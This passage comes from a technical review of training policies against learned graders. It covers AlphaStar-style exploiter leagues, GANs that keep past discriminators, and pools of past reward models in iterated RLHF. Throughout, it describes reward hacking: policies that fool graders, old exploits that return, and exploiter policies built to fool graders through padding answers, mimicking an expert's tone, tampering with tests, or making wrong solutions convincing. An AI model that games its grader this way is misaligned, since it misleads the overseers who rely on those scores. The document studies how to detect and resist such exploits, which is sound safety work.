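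The main exploiters also did worse as training went on, which Vinyals and colleagues take as a sign that the main agents were becoming more robust. But the exploiters might equally have become too weak to find the remaining flaws. Huang, Wu and colleagues favour this second reading in *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* (2023). They point to released games in which strong human players easily beat AlphaStar with uncommon strategies such as the cannon rush, an early attack with defensive turrets. DeepMind had included a cannon rush among the strategies of its held-out test agents, and the main agents had improved against those agents as a group.

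Vinyals and colleagues say that AlphaStar's official ranking does not directly measure how exploitable it was. AlphaStar played anonymously, so opponents could not study it over repeated games.

### Better exploiters

Two later StarCraft projects rebuilt the league with less hardware, and both found that its exploiters needed the most work. *TStarBot-X* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) generated game data at 1/73 of AlphaStar's speed. Its faithful copy of the league failed, and in several attempts the main agent settled on one of two early attacks within days. Prioritised play still helped each agent beat its own past versions, but it did not lead to new strategies.

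Restarting exploiters from the imitation network was part of the problem, because with so little computation they could not catch up with the main agent before their time ran out. Han and colleagues therefore started exploiters from six versions of that network, each tuned on human games with a particular unit or tactic. They also let an exploiter continue from an earlier one that still won between 20% and 50% of its games against the main agent. In week-long comparisons, this made the main agents clearly more robust but improved the league as a whole only slightly.

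AlphaStar's training also included a penalty that pulled each agent's opening play towards that of its own frozen copy from about 12 hours earlier, and performance improved markedly. The penalty restrained the learner and left its opponents unchanged, so this result, like those for moving averages in self-play, supports anchoring the policy to a slower copy of itself. It also shows that such an anchor can be combined with a pool of opponents.

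Huang and colleagues directed their exploiters instead of letting them search freely. Some started from the latest main agent and refined one of its most successful strategies, looking for mistakes in execution. Others started from the imitation network and had to follow strategies that the main agent carried out badly. The researchers also trained all agents to infer what the opponent was building out of sight.

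After ten days, they compared their main agent with one from their own copy of AlphaStar's league, trained with the same resources. Each played every agent from both leagues.

| | Copy of AlphaStar's league | Huang and colleagues' league |
|---|---|---|
| Main agent's average win rate | 70.2% | 84.1% |
| Main agent's worst win rate | 1% | 44% |
| Relative population performance | 0.22 | 0.78 |

The main agent had an average win rate of 70% but lost almost every game to one opponent, which is the weakness prioritising is supposed to remove. Prioritising can only give weight to opponents in the agent's own league, though, and here the worst opponent could come from the other league. The two improvements worked best together. In five-day tests, the full method's worst win rate against rival main agents was 50%, while no version with only some of the changes exceeded 21%.

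Huang and colleagues then trained their agent for 50 days and had three professionals play it 20 times each, with breaks to study recordings. The agent won most of the early games. Its win rate fell as the players learned its habits, but it finished at 50%, 50% and 60% against the three. This is a more demanding test than a ranking from anonymous games, and a grader needs a similar one because a policy trains against it over thousands of attempts.

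### Pools and slow anchors in a fighting game

The closest thing to a direct comparison between a pool and a slow alternative comes from a simple fighting game. *FootsiesGym* (McDonald, Tsang and Kerr, 2026) compared a prioritised pool of past selves, two versions of plain self-play, and EMAgnet, which pulls a player towards a moving average of its own weights. The pool held 16 past copies and supplied a fifth of the opponents, and the rest came from self-play. The priority was mild, with p = 1/2, which would give the exploiter 18% of the pool's games in the example with 19 ordinary players and one exploiter.

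The pool-trained players had a positive average score against players from all the other methods. The researchers then froze every final player and trained new opponents to beat it. These opponents won significantly less often against the pool-trained players than against the moving-average ones. The difference in exploitability between the pool and plain self-play was not significant. The moving-average players beat the plain self-play players in direct matches but were the easiest to exploit, so match results alone would have made them look more robust than they were.

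McDonald and colleagues helped develop the moving average, which had done best in most of the small games its developers tested. They describe all their settings as only roughly tuned. The moving average also ran with a learning rate ten times higher than the pool's and a different bonus for random play, and these differences could account for its result. In the fairest comparison, with the version of self-play that had identical learning settings, the pool improved match results but did not significantly improve robustness. The study also doesn't test a slow opponent, because the moving average here restrains the learner.

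A pool also cannot preserve a strategy that no player has discovered. Random play has about a 0.001% chance of producing the game's powerful charged attack. Only one version of plain self-play learned to use it, and only briefly.

Two other recent projects show the same limits. In the thesis *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), league training and response oracles made players of a two-player game more robust, but a newly trained exploiter still beat every method's best player in more than half their games. *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a racing agent mostly against its own past checkpoints, but drew a quarter of its opponents from a fixed league of 20 other policies because an agent's past selves tend to share its habits. Agents that had learned only alongside each other coordinated well with their training partners but not with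 anyone else. Graders from a single co-training run could likewise share blind spots.

### Which grader counts as hard

One of two ways to apply the league to co-training is to treat the policy as the main agent and past graders as its opponents. The win rate x becomes the average score, between 0 and 1, that a grader gives the current policy, so hard graders are those that give low scores. Weighting graders by (1 − x)^p moves the reward from a mean-score pool towards a *worst-score pool*, in which the reward is the lowest score any member gives.

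In the three-exploit game, this weighting can restart the chase even though no grader is missing. Suppose the pool contains one guard for each exploit and the policy uses only A. Guard A scores it 0 and the other two score it 1, so guard A gets all the weight and exploit B now scores 1. If the policy switches completely to B, all the weight moves to guard B, and the cycle continues indefinitely. A developer can prevent this by splitting more than 60% of the weight equally among the three guards, which keeps each above the required 20%.

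The chase also ends if the policy changes gradually. The exploits it uses most then face the most heavily weighted guards, so its exploits score at most 2/3 on average. Honest answers score 0.8, so they steadily replace the exploits. AlphaStar's main agents changed gradually too, learning in small steps and never jumping to a complete best response.

Prioritising doesn't stop the drift that brought exploit A back under fictitious play, because every past grader gives an honest policy the same score, so the weights stay equal. But when A returns, it lasts for much less time. In round 7 of that example, only one of the six past graders guards against A. With squared weights, that grader's share of the total weight passes 20% once the policy uses A in about 2.3% of its answers, and A then no longer gives the policy an advantage, without anyone training a new grader.

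However, low scores are an unreliable sign of a useful grader. A StarCraft opponent can only be hard by winning, but a grader can simply give every answer a low score. Suppose a pool contains one guard of each kind and the harsh grader that gives every answer 0.1. When the policy is honest, the squared rule puts 87% of the weight on the harsh grader, and honesty's margin over the exploits falls from 0.13 to about 0.02. A developer could correct for harshness by measuring how much lower a grader scores the policy's answers than known good answers to the same questions. This difference would be zero for the harsh grader.

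AlphaStar's self-play games correspond to reward from the newest grader. A newest grader that always has 35% of the weight can stop a new exploit at once, which a large uniform pool can't do. The protection lasts only while later graders keep catching that exploit, so the rest of the pool still matters. Dropping self-play made agents weaker in StarCraft, but it is less certain that dropping the newest grader would also make a policy weaker, because new opponents in a game are usually stronger than old ones, while new graders may just make different mistakes.

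### What an exploiter would be

In the other translation, the grader is the main agent and the exploiters are disposable policies that would never be deployed. A main exploiter would start from the original language model and train only to fool the current grader. A league exploiter would look for answers that fool every grader in the pool. The next grader would then be trained on the answers the exploiters find. This addresses a weakness of fictitious play, in which graders are trained against an exploit only after the real policy has started using it.

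Training exploiters takes a lot of compute because each one needs its own reinforcement learning run. The StarCraft results also suggest giving exploiters different starting points or assigning them strategies, such as padding answers, imitating an expert's tone or tampering with tests. If an exploiter fails, the developer can't tell whether the grader is robust or the search was poor.

The larger obstacle is that a high score from a grader doesn't show whether the policy fooled the grader or wrote a good answer. AlphaStar's agents received 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, and the game's rules determined the result, so a main exploiter that kept winning had found a weakness in its opponent. An exploiter trained only on a grader's score could learn to write better answers instead of finding the grader's weaknesses.

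To reward only real exploits, the developer needs to know the true quality of the answers during the exploiter's training. Labelling 200 answers per stored policy was enough for a payoff table, but a run of 100 steps with 500 answers per step produces 50,000 answers to label. A learned judge could label them, but the exploiter might then learn to exploit the judge.

StarCraft agents were prone to reward hacking wherever their reward was something other than the result of the game. AlphaStar's main agents also received a bonus for following a human build order, the sequence in which a player constructs buildings and units. Huang and colleagues found that this bonus was easy to hack when they gave it to exploiters for unfamiliar strategies. The exploiters built the common units on the list and skipped the crucial ones. Huang and colleagues then changed the bonus to count correct items only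 up to the first mistake.

For tasks with a checkable final answer, a developer can avoid the labelling. The exploiter receives a solution already known to be wrong and may rewrite anything except its final answer. Any high score is then a grading error, as unambiguous as a win in StarCraft. Hong and colleagues already used an assistant model to produce wrong solutions to mathematics problems, and an exploiter of this kind would go further by training to make them convincing. Essays, advice and open-ended research have no such check, so the exploiter's reward would have to come from people or another grader.

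## Training image generators against past discriminators

GANs were the first large test of co-training with a learned grader. Between 2016 and 2018, several groups tried to stop them from cycling by adding some form of memory. The networks were small and the images crude by today's standards, but the groups faced the same problem as developers who update a reward model during training.

A discriminator outputs D(x), its estimate of the probability that image x is real, and the generator learns to raise D on its own images. Labeling the discriminator's training data takes no work, because every generated image counts as fake, however good it looks. An exploit here is a kind of fake that the discriminator classifies as real.

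### Old fakes that worked again

In *Catastrophic forgetting and mode collapse in GANs*, Thanh-Tung and Tran (2018) trained a small GAN to imitate points in eight clusters around a circle. The generator produced points in only one small region at a time. Whenever the discriminator learned to reject that region, the generator moved to another, and it went round the circle indefinitely. The discriminator from step 3,500 classified fakes from step 3,000 as real. This exploit recurrence happened because the discriminator trained only on the latest fakes.

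Discriminators also forget when trained on images. In *Generative Adversarial Network Training is a Continual Learning Problem*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2018) collected sets of 70,000 fake handwritten digits at regular points in a GAN's training. They then trained a fresh discriminator on each set in turn, without revisiting earlier sets. Its accuracy on each set fell steeply once it trained on the next. The test may exaggerate the problem because the discriminator trained to convergence on every set. In an ordinary GAN, it takes only a few steps before the generator changes.

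### Two queues of past models

Ge, Xia and colleagues (2018), in *Fictitious GAN*, applied fictitious play to both networks. Their method keeps one queue of past discriminators and another of past generators, and each round trains two new models:

new D = the discriminator that maximises E[log D(x)] + (1/n)·Σᵢ E[log(1 − D(Gᵢ(z)))]

new G = the generator that minimises (1/n)·Σᵢ E[log(1 − Dᵢ(G(z)))]

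Here x is a real image, z is the random input that a generator turns into an image, and E is an average over many such images or inputs. Each sum runs over the n models in a queue. In practice, each network takes a few gradient steps on its objective and then joins its queue, and the oldest model drops out when the queue is full.

The first line seems to require n generators, but one mixed set of fakes is enough. Write pᵢ(x) for the probability that generator i produces image x. That generator contributes the sum of pᵢ(x)·log(1 − D(x)) over all images. Since pᵢ(x) enters only as a multiplier, the objective is linear in it, and averaging over the generators gives:

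(1/n)·Σᵢ Σₓ pᵢ(x)·log(1 − D(x)) = Σₓ p̄(x)·log(1 − D(x)), where p̄(x) = [p₁(x) + … + pₙ(x)]/n

A set with an equal number of images from each past generator has exactly the distribution p̄, so a developer can save old images and delete the generators that made them. The second line requires the developer to keep the old discriminators, because they have to score every new image the generator makes.

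The same formula gives the best discriminator. If an image has probability r among real images, the discriminator's output D for that image should maximise r·log D + p̄·log(1 − D). Setting the derivative to zero gives D = r/(r + p̄).

Ge and colleagues show how a generator and discriminator can cycle, using a dataset with only two "images", 0 and 1, where a quarter of the real ones are 1. If the generator produces only 0, the best discriminator gives 0 a score of 0.75/(0.75 + 1) = 0.43 and 1 a score of 0.25/0.25 = 1, so the generator switches to producing only 1. The scores then become 1 for 0 and 0.2 for 1, so the generator switches back and never learns to produce a mixture. Under fictitious play, each new generator also produces only one image, but the average over all generators converges to 25% ones.

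Ge and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If every model is an exact best response to the other side's history, the average output of the generators converges to the distribution of real images, and the latest discriminator converges to a score of 1/2. The proof relies on Danskin's theorem for continuous games, which needs a continuous payoff, but the payoff here is not continuous if D can reach exactly 1, because log(1 − D) is then minus infinity. In the two-image example, a single stored discriminator with D = 1 would keep the generator on that image forever. Capping D just below 1 avoids this.

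The theorem describes a good generator but does not promise a good grader. A discriminator that scores every image 1/2 cannot guide a new generator, and the average over all stored discriminators eventually gives every image the same score too. In the three-exploit game, honest answers still outscore exploits at equilibrium, but a GAN has no such margin because its discriminator is trained to label even a perfect imitation as fake.

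### How the pool adds up its verdicts

The generator's formula averages logarithms instead of scores, which can change what the generator learns. Suppose one image gets 0.999 from one of five discriminators and 0.01 from the other four, while another gets 0.5 from all five.

| What the generator maximises | Image that fools one discriminator | Image that all five find doubtful |
|---|---|---|
| Average of D | 0.21 | 0.50 |
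| Average of −log(1 − D), as in Fictitious GAN | 1.39 | 0.69 |
| Average of log D | −3.68 | −0.69 |

The formula in the second row favors an image that four of the five discriminators catch. This is possible because −log(1 − D) has no upper bound. The earlier limit, under which an exploit caught by a fraction f of the pool scores at most 1 − f, applies only to scores between 0 and 1. The third row is a common variant that Thanh-Tung and Tran also trained. It gives a low score to any image that even one discriminator confidently rejects, so it works more like a worst-score pool. A developer who averages log-probabilities from several graders would face the same choice between formulas.

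### Five stored models on real images

Ge and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits, celebrity faces and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They measured quality on CIFAR-10 with the *Inception score*, introduced in *Improved Techniques for Training GANs* (Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2016). To compute the score, an image classifier labels 50,000 generated images. The score is high if the classifier gives one label a high probability for each image and the labels vary widely across the set.

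| Model | Standard training | Fictitious GAN |
|---|---|---|
| DCGAN, a standard design of the time | 6.16 | 6.63 |
| DCGAN trained with class labels | 7.16 | 7.27 |

Real photographs score 11.24. The gains are modest and may not be real. Ge and colleagues copied the scores for the standard models from other papers, so the models in each row may differ in more than whether they trained against past discriminators. They also report a score of 6.72 for a DCGAN they reproduced themselves, but don't make clear which version it was. If it was the version without labels, the model trained with fictitious play did slightly worse. If it was the version with labels, the true gain was 0.55 rather than 0.11.

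Scores tended to rise with the number of stored models under two different training objectives. With one objective, the score dipped slightly at four models, which the paper attributes to random variation. But both queues always had the same length, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of old discriminators from that of old fakes. A buffer of past images might have produced the whole gain with far fewer resources.

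GPU memory also limited the queue to five models. In the published algorithm, one model joins each queue every round, so the pool covers only the last five rounds of a run of about 150,000 generator steps. It could not keep protecting against an exploit from much earlier in the run. Such a pool mostly smooths over recent changes, much as a slow grader does, and the theorem about responding to the entire history doesn't apply to it.

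### Storing weights, images or whole models

Three other methods from the same period differ in what they store. Salimans and colleagues proposed *historical averaging*. *Learning from Simulated and Unsupervised Images through Adversarial Training* (Shrivastava, Pfister and colleagues, 2016) keeps a buffer of past images. *An Online Learning Approach to Generative Adversarial Networks* (Grnarova, Levy and colleagues, 2017) keeps whole models, as Fictitious GAN does.

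| Method | What it stores | What the experiment measured | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salimans and colleagues | A running average of each network's weights | Image quality when training without class labels | Considerably worse | Some recognisable objects |
| Shrivastava and colleagues | Past generated images | Error of a gaze estimator trained on the images | 12.2° | 7.8° |
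| Grnarova and colleagues | Past discriminators and generators | Classes generated, out of 1,000 | 629 | 795 with ten past states |

Historical averaging adds a penalty to each network's loss, equal to the squared distance between its current weights and the average of its past weights. Salimans and colleagues based it loosely on fictitious play, and in small games like the length game it found equilibria that ordinary gradient descent circled without reaching. But neither network faces an old opponent. As *From GAN to WGAN* (2019) explains, the penalty discourages weights from changing too dramatically, so the method slows both the policy and the grader. Historical averaging also did not prevent a sharp drop in image quality when Salimans and colleagues removed a component that let the discriminator compare images within a batch.

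The image buffer comes closest to the pooled-samples result. Shrivastava and colleagues trained a network to make computer-drawn eyes look like photographs, which they then used to train a gaze estimator, a second network that predicts where a person is looking. They observed that a discriminator that sees only the latest images may forget earlier artefacts, which lets the generator reintroduce them. They therefore took half the fakes in each discriminator batch from the current generator and half from a buffer of earlier images. Without the buffer, the refined images had obvious artefacts around the corners of the eyes, and the gaze estimator trained on them had an error of 12.2°, worse than the 11.2° it reached when trained on the unrefined drawings.

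However, this buffer gives more weight to recent images. After each step, new images replace randomly chosen old ones, so an image's chance of surviving falls exponentially with age. If the buffer holds ten batches and each step replaces half a batch, an image lasts 20 steps on average, and fewer than 1% survive 100 steps. Reservoir sampling, which Heinrich and Silver used for poker, would weight all past images equally.

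Grnarova and colleagues store past models in a queue that initially covers about one pass through the training data, and the gaps between stored models grow as training continues. Their theory also combines a pool with a slow grader. The generator is trained against all past discriminators, while a penalty keeps the discriminator from moving far in any one round. The proof needs this penalty because without it, the generator that does best against past discriminators could do poorly against the next one. The gap to equilibrium then shrinks as t^(−1/2), the rate in Karlin's conjecture. But the theorem covers only single-layer discriminators and assumes that each round finds the best possible generator.

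Memory also made results more consistent. In a test with images of three digits, which have 1,000 possible classes, the standard deviation in the number of classes generated over ten runs fell from 121 without memory to 37 with ten past states. On CIFAR-10, the researchers took real photographs that the generators had not trained on and searched for the closest image each generator could produce. The average error fell from 59.5 with no past states to 56.7 with five, 53.8 with ten and 46.8 with 25. A test on faces was less conclusive. In one version, the average number of test images that the generator appeared unable to produce fell from 2,568 to 1,007, but the standard deviations were larger than the averages, at 4,148 and 1,805.

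Computation grows in proportion to the number of stored models, although these models can run in parallel. The theorem concerns the mixture of all the generators, but the researchers drew all test images from the newest one, which evidently also benefited from the stored models.

### Protecting the discriminator instead

Later work mostly tried to make a single discriminator more stable. The *gradient penalty* limits how steeply the discriminator's score changes between similar images, and *spectral normalisation* constrains the discriminator's weights. Both methods restrict how the score varies between images, not how quickly it changes during training, so neither is a pool or a slow grader. The 2019 survey *Stabilizing Generative Adversarial Networks* lists historical averaging only among heuristics to use alongside such techniques.

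Thanh-Tung and Tran suggest why gradient penalties work. In their ordinary GANs, the discriminator's score often simply rose with distance from the current fakes, so it pushed the generator away from them without directing it towards real images. With a gradient penalty, every real digit they examined was a local peak in the score, and generated digits changed less from one stage of training to the next. They also say that optimisers with momentum help, because these carry information from earlier updates into later ones. In *Self-Supervised GAN to Counter Forgetting* (2018), Chen, Zhai and Houlsby gave the discriminator an extra self-supervised task to help it retain useful features.

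Liang and colleagues protected the discriminator's old knowledge more directly, by penalising changes to each weight according to how much that weight mattered for recognising earlier fakes. They describe this as slowing the discriminator separately for each weight. They compared their method with other approaches on the eight clusters, running each method ten times.

| Method | Inception score (real data: 7.87) | Standard deviation |
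|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GAN | 2.84 | 2.33 |
| Historical averaging of the discriminator | 7.31 | 0.16 |
| Spectral normalisation | 6.76 | 2.02 |
| Protecting important weights | 7.67 | 0.11 |
| Spectral normalisation and protecting important weights | 7.71 | 0.06 |

The second row is good evidence for slowing the grader. The experiment restrained only the discriminator, penalizing it for moving away from a moving average of its own weights, and most of the failure disappeared. This penalty damps the discriminator's own movement, unlike scoring with a delayed copy, which widened the swings in the length game. Fictitious GAN also covered all eight clusters in a similar test, but none of these papers compares the two methods directly.

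On CIFAR-10, protecting important weights helped less when the discriminator was already stable. Liang and colleagues measured this with the Fréchet Inception distance, which is lower when the features of generated and real images are more alike. The distance fell from 41.4 to 34.8 for DCGAN, but only from 30.2 to 29.7 for a model with a gradient penalty and from 27.2 to 25.5 for one with spectral normalisation.

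Later work has used memory of past examples or models in related problems. *A Comprehensive Survey of Forgetting in Deep Learning Beyond Continual Learning* (2023) describes a setting where one model learns from another using examples made by a generator. As the generator changes, the learner forgets what it learned from older examples. To reduce this forgetting, some methods store those examples or learn to regenerate them, while another keeps a moving average of the generator. In *When Generative Replay Meets Evolving Deepfakes* (2025), a detector of forged faces learns from one collection of forgeries after another. Its detection improved when it trained on more recreated forgeries from earlier collections. But the forgeries came from fixed datasets and did not adapt to the detector, so the result concerns forgetting rather than a contest in which the generator and detector adapt to each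 other.

### What image scores leave out

An Inception score measures a generator's output at one point in training, so it doesn't show whether a fake from 10,000 steps earlier would fool the current discriminator. Two runs could end with the same score even if one discriminator still rejected every old fake and the other now accepted most of them as real, as long as the generator had not yet returned to producing them.

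Counting the classes a generator covers has the same limitation, because a generator stuck on a few classes gets the same count as one passing through them as part of a cycle. The gaze experiment shows that a buffer removes artefacts, but not whether those artefacts had disappeared earlier and then come back.

The Inception score can also be exploited. Salimans and colleagues warn that a generator trained directly to maximise it would produce images that fool the classifier, so they recommend the score only as a rough guide for models trained another way.

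The experiments with stored models, image buffers or historical averaging produced better images, but this is only indirect evidence that memory prevents old exploits from returning. Measuring recurrence would require a table of checkpoint pairings like the one Olsson and colleagues built for an ordinary GAN, or at least a test on old fakes like the one in Liang and colleagues' forgetting experiment, and none of these experiments reported either.

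## Combining past reward models when training language models

Developers of chat models often retrain the reward model in rounds. In each round they collect comparisons of the latest policy's answers, train a new reward model on them, and train the policy against it. After a few rounds they have several old reward models, which could serve as a grader pool without extra training. They only have to decide how to combine the scores into one reward.

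### Mean, minimum or averaged weights

Write Rᵢ(x, y) for the score that the ith of k reward models gives answer y to question x, and φᵢ for that model's weights. Three simple rules are:

mean score = [R₁(x, y) + … + Rₖ(x, y)] / k

worst score = the lowest of R₁(x, y), …, Rₖ(x, y)

averaged weights = the score from a single model whose weights are (φ₁ + … + φₖ) / k

In the three-exploit game, a pool with one guard of each kind gives every exploit 2/3 under the mean and 0 under the minimum. Honest answers score 0.8, so both rules deter exploiting. If the graders undervalued honest answers further and gave them 0.6, the policy would earn more by exploiting under the mean, but it would still earn more by being honest under the minimum.

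The minimum also avoids two weaknesses of the uniform average. Protection against old exploits can't weaken as the pool grows, because one grader that catches an exploit is enough. A new exploit also stops being rewarded as soon as one grader catches it, instead of when a fifth of the pool does.

Averaging the graders' weights can't let one grader's low score determine the reward, as taking the minimum score does. When the weights are close together, the averaged model's score approximates the mean of the graders' scores, so it will probably be closer to the mean than to the minimum.

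In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues also tested a compromise that subtracts λ times the variance of the scores from their mean. An exploit with scores of 0, 1 and 1 has a mean of 2/3 and a variance of 2/9. With λ = 0.5, a setting that worked well in their experiments, it would score 2/3 − 1/9 = 0.56, just below an honest answer's 0.6.

### What a veto costs

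When the reward is the minimum of the graders' scores, one wrong rejection is enough to reject a good answer. If ten graders each wrongly reject 5% of good answers, independently of each other, all ten accept a good answer with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so about 40% of good answers are rejected. If the reward were the mean score instead, good answers would lose only 5% of their reward on average.

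A developer could instead use the second-lowest score, so that an answer scores low only if at least two graders give it a low score. The table shows how much this helps if the graders only pass or fail each answer.

| Graders in the pool | Good answers rejected by at least one | Good answers rejected by at least two |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 9% |
| 30 | 79% | 45% |
| 100 | 99% | 96% |

The second-lowest score works well in a small pool, but it would still reward an exploit that only one grader catches. In a pool of 100, neither the lowest nor the second-lowest score leaves much reward for good work. Taking the mean of those 100 scores would give an exploit that one grader catches and 99 accept a score of 0.99, above an honest answer's 0.95.

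Real graders' errors overlap, so the true losses are probably smaller than these. But graders that reject the same good answers may also miss the same exploits, which would make the pool less useful.

### Putting scores on one scale

The same score can also mean different things from different reward models. In this made-up example, the older reward model catches an exploit that the newer one misses.

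| | Honest answer | Exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Older grader | 10 | 7 |
| Newer grader | 1 | 2 |
| Mean | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| Minimum | 1 | 2 |

Taking the minimum favors the exploit because the newer grader's scores are lower throughout, so the older grader has no influence. If the developer first subtracts each grader's average for the question, the honest answer gets 1.5 from the older grader and −0.5 from the newer one, and the exploit gets −1.5 and 0.5. The honest answer then has the higher minimum, −0.5 compared with −1.5 for the exploit.

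Such offsets arise from the way reward models learn. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the standard model of preferences, the probability that people prefer answer y₂ to answer y₁ is σ(R(x, y₂) − R(x, y₁)), where σ converts any number into a probability. Because this probability depends only on the difference between the scores, adding any constant to all of a reward model's scores for a question leaves its predictions unchanged, and the constant can vary from question to question. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, point out that this makes the minimum and the median meaningless unless the developer corrects for it. They added a small training penalty that pushes the two scores in each comparison towards a sum of zero.

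That correction comes too late for past graders that are already frozen. The remedy for the harsh grader also works for these. The developer compares each score with the score that the same grader gives a known good answer.

The spread of the scores matters too, because a grader whose scores vary ten times as much as the others' will dominate the mean. In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) convert each score s to (s − μ)/τ, where μ and τ are the grader's typical score and spread on a separate calibration set. They warn that a single μ per grader doesn't remove offsets that vary between questions.

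### Running several graders

Suppose a training run produces 50,000 answers, and each grader has 7 billion parameters. With ten graders, the developer has to compute 500,000 scores. At two bytes per parameter, the graders' weights take up 140 GB of memory, compared with 14 GB for a single grader.

Scoring each answer with one randomly chosen grader reduces the computation needed for a pool that uses the mean score, but it doesn't work for a pool that uses the minimum. If only one of k graders catches an exploit, a random choice picks that grader only one time in k. With pass-or-fail graders, a developer can stop at the first rejection, which saves time on bad answers, but good answers still have to go through the whole pool. Averaging the graders' weights avoids this extra computation because only one model has to run.

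Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, replaced separate reward models with one network that had three small output layers, called heads, and used the lowest of the three scores. With 1.3-billion-parameter reward models and a 6.7-billion-parameter gold reward model, the three heads did about as well as three separate models and took less time and memory. The network with three heads needed only one pass through the training data, while each separate model needed three.

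Building a pool of past graders this way would be difficult because the heads and the network beneath them learn together. If a developer froze an old head but kept training the network, the head would receive different inputs and its outputs would change. To preserve the old grader, the developer would have to freeze the network too.

LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to a frozen model, suit past graders better. The developer stores one base model, plus one adapter per round. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which ensembles of adapters resisted reward hacking better than ensembles of heads. Adapters save memory but little computation, because each answer must still pass through the network once per grader.

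### Reward models that differ only by chance

Much of the evidence on combining reward models comes from *ensembles*, whose members train at the same time, usually on the same data. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on identical comparisons. The models differed only in the random starting values of their output layers and the order in which they saw the data. In some experiments, the researchers mislabelled a quarter of the comparisons to imitate disagreement between human labellers.

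They first used the ensemble to pick the best of up to 12,500 answers to each question. The minimum and the variance penalty showed no overoptimisation, but the mean did when a quarter of the labels were wrong. In reinforcement learning, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced overoptimisation without eliminating it. Adding a small KL penalty eliminated the rest without noticeably reducing quality. A single reward model needed a KL penalty 20 times as strong, which reduced quality.

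These results favour the minimum, but later ones don't. Eisenstein and colleagues, who used human preferences and corrected for offsets, found the minimum generally worse than the alternatives. The mean was usually the best or close to it, though the differences between rules were small. Afrin and Shihab had five graders pick the best of 32 answers to maths questions. The chosen answer was correct 10.8% of the time with the minimum and 10.0% with the mean, a difference well within the margin of error. This test was not very sensitive, because the model that wrote the answers was weak and only 3% of them were correct.

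The choice of reward models to combine had a clearer effect in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments. They pretrained five copies of a language model with different random seeds, then trained five reward models from each. The reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data, but their scores differed much more on answers that a policy had optimised, especially between reward models from different pretraining runs.

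On one summarisation task, summaries selected using a single reward model beat the starting policy's in 85.3% of cases, according to a larger reward model. Averaging the scores of five reward models that shared a pretraining run raised this to 87.3%, and averaging the scores of five from different runs raised it to 90%. Averaging the models' weights can't easily exploit the differences between pretraining runs, because networks from separate runs generally don't store the same features in the same places.

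### Reward models from successive rounds

Unlike the members of these ensembles, each grader in a pool of past graders has learned from a different policy's answers. If the third policy discovered an exploit, the fourth reward model's training data may include examples of it labelled as bad, while the first three models' data include none. A low score from the fourth model is then better evidence about the exploit than high scores from the other three. This is a reason to use the lowest score in the pool, and it doesn't apply to models trained on identical data.

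Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested such pools. Their policy had 410 million parameters, their reward models 70 or 160 million, and the gold reward model 7 billion. The instructions came from AlpacaFarm, a public dataset for simulating human feedback. Each round had four steps:

1. The latest policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold reward model chose the better one.
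2. The researchers trained a new reward model on these choices, always starting from the same base model.
3. They used the new reward model alone or combined it with those from earlier rounds, by the mean, the minimum or averaged weights.
4. They trained the policy against the result for 6,000 steps.

They also varied the data in step 2 and the policy's starting point in step 4. The reward model could learn from only the latest comparisons, from all rounds' comparisons, or from a sample of all rounds no larger than one round's data. The policy could restart from its original version, continue from the previous round, or start from a blend. Each run lasted four rounds. Most set-ups had eight random seeds, but the natural baseline for the pools, which used only the latest data and reward model and restarted the policy each round, had four, so small differences from it are uncertain.

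After a single round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy had moved far enough from its starting version. After four rounds, the gold score stayed positive at the same distance, whether the reward came from the latest model or from a combination. The mean of all past reward models was not significantly better than the latest one alone. Averaging the models' weights worked about as well as the mean, and the two differed noticeably only at intermediate distances. Alexandre Ramé and colleagues, who introduced weight-averaged reward models in 2024, had found that these models beat ensembles, but Wolf and colleagues point out that the earlier work combined models trained on much more similar data.

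The best results came from training a single reward model on all the comparisons so far. In round 4, that model had been trained on 4,000 comparisons, while each model in a pool had been trained on 1,000. A reward model trained on a mixed sample of normal size did only slightly better than one trained on the latest data, so the advantage seems to come mainly from more data, and much less from including earlier rounds.

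Pools did better with larger reward models. When the researchers moved from 70 to 160 million parameters, taking the mean or the minimum of the pool's scores improved most, and by round 4 both methods came close to the single model trained on all the data. Larger models probably score fewer good answers too low, which would help the minimum in particular. Every method still led to some overoptimisation after four rounds.

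The paper's test of the minimum may not have been fair, because its formulas combine the reward models' raw scores without correcting for offsets. If one round's model generally gave lower scores than the others, the minimum would mostly have been that model's score.

This experiment comes closer than the StarCraft or image-generation studies to comparing a pool of past graders with an average of their parameters, since both rules combined reward models from the same kind of sequence. But it doesn't test a slow grader, because every reward model started afresh and the policy trained against a frozen reward for 6,000 steps at a time. Adding the fourth model did move the average only a quarter of the way towards that model's weights, but the researchers didn't vary that fraction.

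The experiment also does not measure cycling. Wolf and colleagues mention that retraining might lead overoptimisation to recur in different forms, but they tracked only the gold score, the reward models' scores and the policy's distance from its starting point. An exploit could have disappeared in round 2 and returned in round 4 while the gold score kept rising. They could have checked for this by scoring each run's four policies with its four reward models, which requires only 16 pairings per run.

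In the most successful set-up, the policy also restarted from its original version every round, so it kept no behaviour learned from earlier reward models. When it continued from the previous round instead, it could not recover from early overoptimisation, and its average gold score never rose above zero in rounds 3 and 4.

According to an appendix, theory doesn't establish whether repeated retraining converges. A known theorem gives conditions under which it converges to a reward model that another round of retraining wouldn't change. One condition is that a small change in the reward model changes the policy's answers only slightly. Reinforcement learning generally violates this condition, because a small change in reward can make a completely different answer the best one.

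### Exploits that fool every grader

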